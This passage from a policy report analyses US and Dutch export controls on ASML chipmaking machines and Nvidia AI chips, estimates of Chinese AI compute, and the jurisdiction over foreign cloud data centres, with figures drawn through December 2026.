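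American and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks about the sale of a $150 million EUV machine to China. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. The export licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, officials gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and the machine was not shipped. The refusal in 2019 was a Dutch decision under Dutch law, although Fortune (2024) credited American rules with blocking EUV sales.

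In October 2022 the United States introduced broad controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It reached a deal in principle with Japan and the Netherlands the following January, according to *Select U.S. and allied semiconductor policies*. Both allies tightened their rules in 2023. The Dutch rules required licences for ASML's most advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000 and newer models. In January 2024 ASML said it did not expect to receive any such licences for China that year, and the curbs would cost it 10 to 15 percent of its equipment sales there, as Mint's *US-China tech war* reports.

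ASML still had Dutch licences to ship several advanced machines before January, but it cancelled some of the orders after American officials asked it to, according to Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*.

American law had a more direct effect on two slightly older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. In October 2023 the United States dropped its minimum content threshold for these machines, so even a small amount of American content could make them subject to American licensing if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained control of the decision by introducing its own licensing requirement for these models, a restriction the United States wanted, and ASML no longer had to apply to Washington.

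The Dutch government added licence requirements for certain measuring and inspection equipment in January 2025. That month Prime Minister Dick Schoof said that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" but that the two countries were "aligned" on China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). In November 2025 the European Union extended some of the Dutch controls, including those on immersion machines, to all its member states.

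The 2019 refusal is the best evidence that alliance and persuasion mattered more than legal reach at first, because the United States had looked for a legal way to block the sale and found none. From 2022, the influence of alliance and persuasion is harder to separate from that of legal reach. Dutch ministers had their own security concerns about China, but they also knew that the United States might act without them, as it did in 2023.

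Persuasion had limits. In April 2024, American officials were urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that China had bought before the Dutch controls took effect. More than two years later, ASML was still servicing machines in China.

### What China did with older machines

Chinese chipmakers could still buy many DUV machines under the controls, and they bought heavily. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (December 2026). It cites an estimate that the stock of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340. More than half therefore arrived after the Dutch restricted the best models. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the purchases from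 2024 to early 2026 at more than $13 billion.

Even before this buying spree, SMIC had gone further with DUV than experts expected. In 2022 it used multi-patterning to make 7-nanometre chips, when leading manufacturers elsewhere had moved on to EUV for their newest products. The term "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of chips rather than the width of any feature. SMIC now uses multi-patterning to make Huawei's AI processors.

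The method is expensive. Industry insiders think only about 40 percent of the chips on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80 percent. At those yields SMIC needs two wafers to get as many good chips as a competitor gets from one, and each wafer takes more exposures. China can make some advanced chips, but denying it EUV machines raises the cost and limits the quantity. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese companies cannot shrink their circuits any further with the machines they have.

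China is also building its own immersion machines. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has started production and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five machines with ASML's 130 a year. The Chinese model also needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. For the next few years, the machines China has already imported will matter much more than the ones it can build.

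### The Chinese EUV prototype

By early 2025 a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that fills nearly a whole factory floor. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarises a Reuters investigation of the project. Former ASML engineers worked on the prototype, which used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. It produced EUV light but no working chips. Its optics were still well behind those of Zeiss, whose mirrors take months to make and align.

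The official target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML's history supports the later date, since the company needed five years, with help from Zeiss and Cymer, to get from its first main EUV model to a machine for mass production. Earlier forecasts were too optimistic. The CSIS paper reported that Huawei was aiming to make 5-nanometre chips with its own EUV machine by 2026 and to reach volume production by 2027, but James found in August 2026 that the prototype had not yet produced chips. China claimed a breakthrough that autumn, but the gap with ASML was still wide (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

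If the first working chips arrive between 2028 and 2030, China will have gone without EUV production for nine to 11 years after the Dutch licence expired. The refusal did not cause all of that delay. Even with one machine in 2019, SMIC would have needed years of practice and many more machines to produce chips in volume, and it would have depended on ASML to keep the machines running. The refusal also gave China a strong reason to build its own machine sooner.

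### The dispute over the MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act, a bill to make allies match American controls. Under the draft (US House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026), American officials would first ask allied governments to restrict certain equipment throughout China and to stop companies from supplying or servicing listed Chinese factories. Those governments would have 150 days to comply, with a possible 90-day extension. If they did not, and further delay would harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions itself, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

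The bill covers all immersion machines, while the Dutch restrict only the more advanced ones. According to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), who is one of the sponsors, the bill would cut off every factory run by Huawei, SMIC and three other Chinese chipmakers.

The Dutch government has lobbied openly against the bill. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma agreed that sensitive technology should not end up where it could harm Dutch security, but said that preventing this "must happen on a voluntary basis", according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. In November, foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing that the Dutch were focused on stopping the bill. The Dutch had accepted successive restrictions while the final decision was formally theirs, but they objected to a law that would take that decision away from them.

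The Dutch also have more to lose this time. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. Its finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML could also face penalties in China, which this year adopted decrees against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

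A ban on new sales would now take longer to have an effect, because China's two main memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A servicing ban would work sooner. IO+ expects yields to start falling within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* also treats servicing as the critical part of the bill.

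But a servicing ban might also help China's own lithography industry. One lithography veteran expects ASML's machines would then pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. Chinese factories would probably lose output at first, while ASML would lose its servicing income and its remaining control over the machines. The damage would also spread beyond AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it needs DUV machines to make more.

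The United States still depends on the Dutch authorities to enforce Dutch controls. In meetings that Bloomberg reported in June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders he was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML replied that none had, and American officials declined to show Bloomberg their evidence. Sjoerdsma said any investigation would be a matter for Dutch customs.

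The MATCH Act would let the United States deny China more machines and services without Dutch consent, if ASML obeyed. It would not let American officials run ASML or replace the work of Dutch and German engineers. In early December 2026, Congress had not decided whether to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which almost always passes.

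## AI chips and Chinese AI, 2022 to 2026

While American officials were pressing the Dutch over ASML's machines, they also restricted sales of finished AI chips to China. They could do this more directly because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. China has nearly everything else that an AI industry needs.

### Who holds what

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that quickly feed data to the logic dies. Nvidia designs its chips and supplies CUDA, the software that programmers use to run them, but TSMC makes the logic dies in Taiwan. Three companies supply nearly all the HBM, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean.

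Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares how concentrated these stages are using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, cloud services score 1,410, and HBM scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory, scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90 percent of it. Foreign companies mostly control the most concentrated stages, so American control over chips depends on Taiwanese and Korean companies refusing Chinese orders, as well as on Dutch machines.

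Chinese companies have sometimes obtained foreign parts anyway. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The United States had cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories in 2020, but SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* counts 2.9 million TSMC dies in Huawei's supply, enough for about 1.85 million Ascend chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out how chip factories should check their customers.

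China has skilled researchers and its own training methods. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, nearly matched the best American models in February 2025. China also has plenty of electricity, having added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Its home market is huge, with 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025 by a government-backed count, although ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that this includes anyone who had tried an AI feature once. China's chip industry, which includes Huawei, the chip factory SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, is growing but cannot yet supply what the country's AI developers want.

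### Weaker chips for China, 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security described these chips as "critical for military advantage". Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions just weak enough to sell without a licence. Chinese companies bought 790,000 of them, by CSIS's count, before new rules in October 2023 banned them too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the 2023 rules as closing loopholes. Nvidia then designed an even weaker chip for China, the H20.

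In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and put 140 more organisations on its Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). A month later the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

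In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened its controls on China by requiring export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia warned investors of a $5.5 billion charge, as Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu* ("Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell by almost half in four years") reports. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The administration agreed to allow sales again that summer, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

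### Two governments, two vetoes

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The chip was then one generation behind Nvidia's best. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes it as about six times as powerful as the H20.

The Commerce Department wrote the conditions into a rule in January 2026, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* summarises. Exports to China could not reduce supplies for American customers or exceed half the number of chips sold to them. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the American government collected a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country. According to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), congressional records show that officials had approved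 the export of 879,868 chips to Chinese companies by the end of May, including some made by Nvidia's competitor AMD.

China's government then held up the trade. It considered making companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200. In January it told some companies that it would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*. By May the United States had cleared ten buyers, but they held off buying after guidance from Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says Chinese officials worried that chips passing through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. In July a senior American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says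 Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, received the first deliveries of H200s in August. Each had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November several companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

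The H200 trade needed both governments to agree, just as brass needed both metals in Cournot's example. Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October an unofficial seller in China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. But the Chinese government was willing to leave the companies short of chips to avoid becoming more dependent on the United States.

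Nvidia could also afford to lose the business. It sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of its revenue. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

### Where the rules stood in December 2026

Nvidia is not allowed to sell China its newer Blackwell chips or the still newer Vera Rubin line. H200 licences were still available case by case in early December, but Nvidia was not using them.

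A new American rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters already needed licences to ship to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list, with an exception for some American companies. It also limited what Chinese companies could rent abroad and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. Foreign factories that make or package advanced chips now need an American licence to deliver them unless the chip's designer has approved or authorised status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This requirement is meant to make it harder for a front company to order chips for Huawei.

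Congress wants to go further. On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to put three bills into the annual defence act, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, taking the decision away from the president. The Chip Security Act would require chips sent abroad to be trackable. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, has been softened to let ASML service restricted machines with American permission. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final package.

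### The case for controlling compute

Sastry and colleagues made an early case for controls in 2024, judging compute the most practical point at which to govern AI. Officials can withhold chips, and they can also detect a large data centre and count the chips in it. The Chip Security Act relies on this ability to find and count chips. Nvidia and other companies had said that tracking chips might be technically infeasible, but at the end of November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use software that can locate the chips.

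The best evidence for this view is how little compute China can produce for itself. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within Epoch's margin of error.

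Memory is the main constraint. Epoch worked out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Huawei chip | Source of its memory | Estimated output, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably Chinese memory slower than HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung HBM stockpiled by 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

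About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch assumes the stockpile will run out in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output might stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese companies will make much more HBM by then, but Nvidia's chips are also improving. In 2028 Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and do nine times as much computing with each gigabyte.

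These are forecasts, and experts have underestimated Chinese factories before, as when SMIC made 7-nanometre chips without EUV. But other sources support the estimate of current output. Epoch's figure of 800,000 chips for 2025 is almost the same as the 805,000 in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million in 2026.

Satellite images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, show how the chip shortage affects a single site. Epoch counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much heat they could remove, and from that how much electricity the chips used. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate which kinds of chips were inside. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* ("China has the energy, but not the chips") says Epoch checked the result against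 the size of the substation and the backup generators.

According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts for computing. It has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's records, the largest site in August 2024 had 80,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger was about 27 months behind in November 2026. The capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

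Horinger has enough electricity to run more chips. But Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as Chinese chips with the same power, so a Chinese site with as much electricity as an American one would have 40 percent of the American site's compute. China's cheap and plentiful power lets it make up for some of the weakness of its chips by running more of them, but only if it has enough chips.

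Horinger contains only Huawei chips, so it shows what China can do with its own hardware but understates the total compute Chinese companies have. These companies also use Nvidia chips bought legally before each new restriction, chips rented abroad, and smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute.

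Supporters of controls also point to how much compute unrestricted sales could give China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. This is plausible, since an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, and three million would be more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. But the article overstates Nvidia's lead when it claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. On Epoch's figures, a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 output.

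### A wasting asset?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because smuggling grows faster than governments can contain it and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. Chatham House also expects countries to gain more from using AI widely than from having the best model, which makes the largest clusters of chips less important. The paper's main example is DeepSeek, which produced a competitive model cheaply by managing memory better and using synthetic (computer-generated) training data. Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' compute, and wants governments to keep them and add checks on who can use advanced models and cloud services.

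The small gap between the best Chinese and American models supports this argument. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud").

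Users also notice little difference in many tasks. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. That 39-point gap means people preferred the American answer about 56 percent of the time. Arena measures what people like in ordinary conversations, so it may miss differences in harder work. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that American and British government experts found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, was well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

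A simple calculation shows how such a large compute gap can produce a lag of only months. Suppose that Chinese developers use the same methods as American ones but always have 1/R as much compute. Suppose also that the leaders' effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, doubles every T months. The Chinese developers then reach each level after

lag = T × log₂R

months. When R is 16, log₂R is 4, because 16 is 2 doubled three times over. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress would expect a lag of about 13 months from the compute gap alone, which implies a T of 3.25 months. Doubling the American advantage to 32 times would add only another 3.25 months, and halving it would take 3.25 months off. Export controls can therefore have a large effect on the number of chips in China and a modest effect on the date when China gets a given model.

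The actual lag is half of those 13 months, and the Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because the new model learns from good answers, its developers need much less compute for trial and error. China denies American accusations that its companies do this "aggressively and maliciously". Nobody outside the companies can measure distillation well, so the figure of half is uncertain. Distillation depends on someone else building the stronger model first, so it helps a developer catch up much more than take the lead.

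Published methods also save compute. American and Chinese researchers describe many of their techniques in papers, and several Chinese companies release models whose weights anyone can download and study. A developer that adopts a published technique doesn't have to spend compute on the approaches that others tried without success. American developers can use DeepSeek's techniques too. If a new method lets everyone train a model with a tenth of the compute, a company with 16 times as much compute as a rival can still do 16 times as much training.

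Efficiency gains steadily reduce the number of chips China needs for any fixed capability, such as today's best translation or coding tool, so US chip controls can delay China's access to that capability but cannot prevent it for long. But these gains do not by themselves reduce the lead of a country that keeps using its extra compute to build something better.

National totals can also exaggerate how far behind the best Chinese developers are. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. It puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has access to 4.6 million, including chips rented abroad. China could in principle give one developer as much compute as OpenAI has, but it would have to take chips from many competing companies and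 cloud customers.

CSIS thinks this kind of concentration matters more than national totals. It expects China to gather enough chips to train a leading model in the near term. But if current trends continue, it expects a single training run to need millions of chips by 2030, and it doubts that China could assemble that many from smuggled, weakened and domestic ones. If CSIS is right, the controls will limit Chinese AI more later in the decade than they have so far, and so are not a wasting asset.

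### Selling chips to keep a customer

Nvidia and its supporters accept that American chips are valuable to China and conclude that the United States should keep selling them. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for CUDA, and would have to rewrite and test those programs before switching to Huawei's chips. Every sale also pays for Nvidia's research instead of Huawei's. In an autumn 2026 interview reported in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said of the American restrictions that "we made a mistake, and this mistake is hard to unwind". Kessler defended the H200 sales on similar grounds, saying they would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

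In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip controls to a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, and he fears that Chinese chips will replace American ones in the same way. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

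The economic theory of coercion supports part of this argument, since a cheap and steady supply discourages customers from developing substitutes. Developers also value Nvidia's software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as full of bugs, poorly documented and unstable. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

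What is known about DeepSeek fits that expectation. Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them, according to *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. But when Hugging Face reviewed developers' published documents, it found only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, that named Huawei's Ascend chips as training hardware. Journalists have widely reported that DeepSeek trains on Ascend, but its own technical reports do not say so (Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*). Companies have reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of disclosure is only weak evidence that they avoid Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by another Chinese company, Meituan, that it trained a model with a trillion weights on a domestic cluster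 of 50,000 AI chips.

Selling chips to keep China dependent works only if its government lets companies buy them. The government blocked purchases of the H200, and Reuters' sources said that regulators had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. According to reports in July, officials would let companies import a limited number of H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). China would get American chips for the work where it finds them hardest to replace, while keeping the rest of its market for Huawei. That would help Chinese developers without making them as dependent as Nvidia's supporters hope.

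More American chip sales to China would also do little to slow Huawei in the short run, because Huawei has enough customers but too little memory to make more chips. Over several years, a protected market probably encourages Chinese companies to invest in new factories, so the controls may have helped Huawei in the way Huang says. But Chinese officials had their own reasons to support Huawei, and they kept supporting it after the United States offered the H200.

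Selling chips does not guarantee sales of other American technology either. Chinese open-weight models can run on Nvidia chips, and their low prices have often made them the most used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models from many companies. The satellite comparison works better as a warning about customers in other countries, who can choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

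### Training, serving and fighting

The controls affect training most at the frontier, where a developer needs many advanced chips working together. A lag of six and a half months would be small in most industries, but its value depends on how fast AI improves and what the leader does with the time. Export controls cause only part of the lag, because American companies would spend much more than Chinese ones even if China could buy any chip it wanted. Goldman Sachs projected that the five largest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's major companies.

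A developer can train a model once and copy its weights to any number of chips, but every answer to a user takes more computing, and the amount varies widely between users. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. ChinaTalk estimates that about 300 million casual users in China each use around 1,000 tokens a day, and that together they need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents, roughly an eightieth of Horinger. A company that uses a trillion tokens a year uses as many tokens as 2.7 million of these people. China can easily offer a simple chatbot to its whole population, but it will struggle to supply AI agents that work all day for millions of businesses.

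Huawei's chips are better suited to serving users than to training. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the weights and the conversation so far from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and can move 8 terabytes a second to and from memory. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can move 4 terabytes a second, and Epoch assumes it costs about $20,000. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but Nvidia's offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Huawei can therefore compete on price for serving users, but it cannot make enough chips.

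Chinese companies are looking for compute wherever they can get it. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices. The card is a less powerful Nvidia product that American rules allow. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and open-weight releases help explain the gap, and the shortage of compute may too.

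American officials justify the controls mainly by their effect on China's armed forces, but they probably restrict military use least, because an army can run a downloaded or specialised model on relatively few chips. One Chinese internet company obtained 10,000 H200s in 2026. These provide about 0.2 percent of the compute that the Institute for Progress thinks China can use, and the Chinese government can give its armed forces priority for such chips. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said of the H200 sales that "we are arming China". The sales may well help Chinese military research, but blocking them would not stop the armed forces from getting the modest number of chips that many of their systems need.

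The controls could matter more to China's military if it needed the most capable general-purpose models, for instance to find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. It would then face the same shortage of training compute and the same lag as DeepSeek. Kimi K3's weaker results in cyber tests suggest that there was such a lag in 2026, although the tests did not cover any models the military keeps secret.

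## Cloud capacity and data centres on foreign soil

A government can block the export of an AI chip, but an exported chip works abroad for years. The chip's power supply, its administrators and the models it runs may then come under three different governments, and its users may be on another continent.

### Four parties to one data centre

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Arland, the country with the copper smelter. Its chips came from the United States under an export licence, and most customers pay to use a model whose weights belong to another American company.

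Arland provides the land and the electricity, and its police can reach everything on the site. It can stop the data centre at once by cutting the power, or it can seize the building, and the chips inside would still work. The owner of the weights would probably have encrypted its copies, but Arland could download an open-weight model for free. Its engineers would have to run thousands of chips without the maker's support, so the service would get worse as parts failed. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares governments that want their own AI with those that fought for control of their oil. A government that seized a data centre would have one advantage over Mossadegh, who needed tankers to export Iran's oil, because it could send the model's answers abroad by cable.

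The operator opens accounts, sets prices and decides whose work runs first. It can shut out one customer without affecting the others, which Arland cannot do by cutting the power.

The American government can refuse to license the next shipment of chips, or attach conditions to it. If the largest data centres keep growing at their recent pace, a centre that equals the largest today but receives no more chips will have about a tenth of the capacity of the largest in two years.

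The owner of a model's weights can withdraw the model without physical access to the data centre, and its own government can order it to. On 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic said the American government had told it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials were worried about a way around the safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers instead of restricting access by nationality. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

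*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic at the end of June and that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July. Foreign customers lost access to two leading models for almost three weeks, although every data centre kept running.

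| Party | Deny | Direct | Profit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Whole site, by cutting power or seizing it | Only with its own engineers and another model | Taxes, rent, electricity sales | Can hold up construction |
| Operator | Any single customer | Yes, while the other three cooperate | Cloud fees | Until customers move elsewhere |
| State that licenses the chips | Future chips | Partly, through licence conditions | Little, unless it charges for licences | Yes, as installed chips fall behind |
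| Owner of the weights | Its own model | Users and terms of its own model | Fees for the model | Until another model is as good |

### Whose land, whose company, whose chips

Hawkins and colleagues measured how often these roles fall to different countries. They studied nine public cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), and three are smaller European companies (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). They used the providers' customer websites to record which AI chips were offered in each "cloud region", a cluster of large connected data centres.

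ITPro reported a count of 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI chips. These 132 were in 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to running finished models. The European Union had 27 of the regions, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

The ranking changes when regions are counted by owner rather than location. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. At least 61 of the American-run regions were therefore outside the United States, and foreign companies ran most of the regions in the European Union. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had AI regions run by their own companies. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, so by the third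 measure nearly all the hosts depended on an American supplier.

The method's main weakness is that it records which types of chip a region has but not how many, as OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains. A region with a hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. China, with 22 regions, looks almost level with the United States, which has 26, though China has far less compute. The count also leaves out small local providers, government supercomputers and the private clusters of AI developers.

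Richardson and colleagues weighted 775 data centre projects outside the United States by reported investment to account for their size. American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects with AI uses, the American share was 56 percent by value. Chinese companies operated projects worth 5 percent of the total. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36 percent, so the true American share could be from 48 to 84 percent. Their figures include projects not yet built, and their data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

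### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced one of the biggest of these projects, the UAE-US AI Campus, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The campus was to cover 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi and use up to 5 gigawatts of power. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42.

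The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are to operate it. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centres in the country would get the rest.

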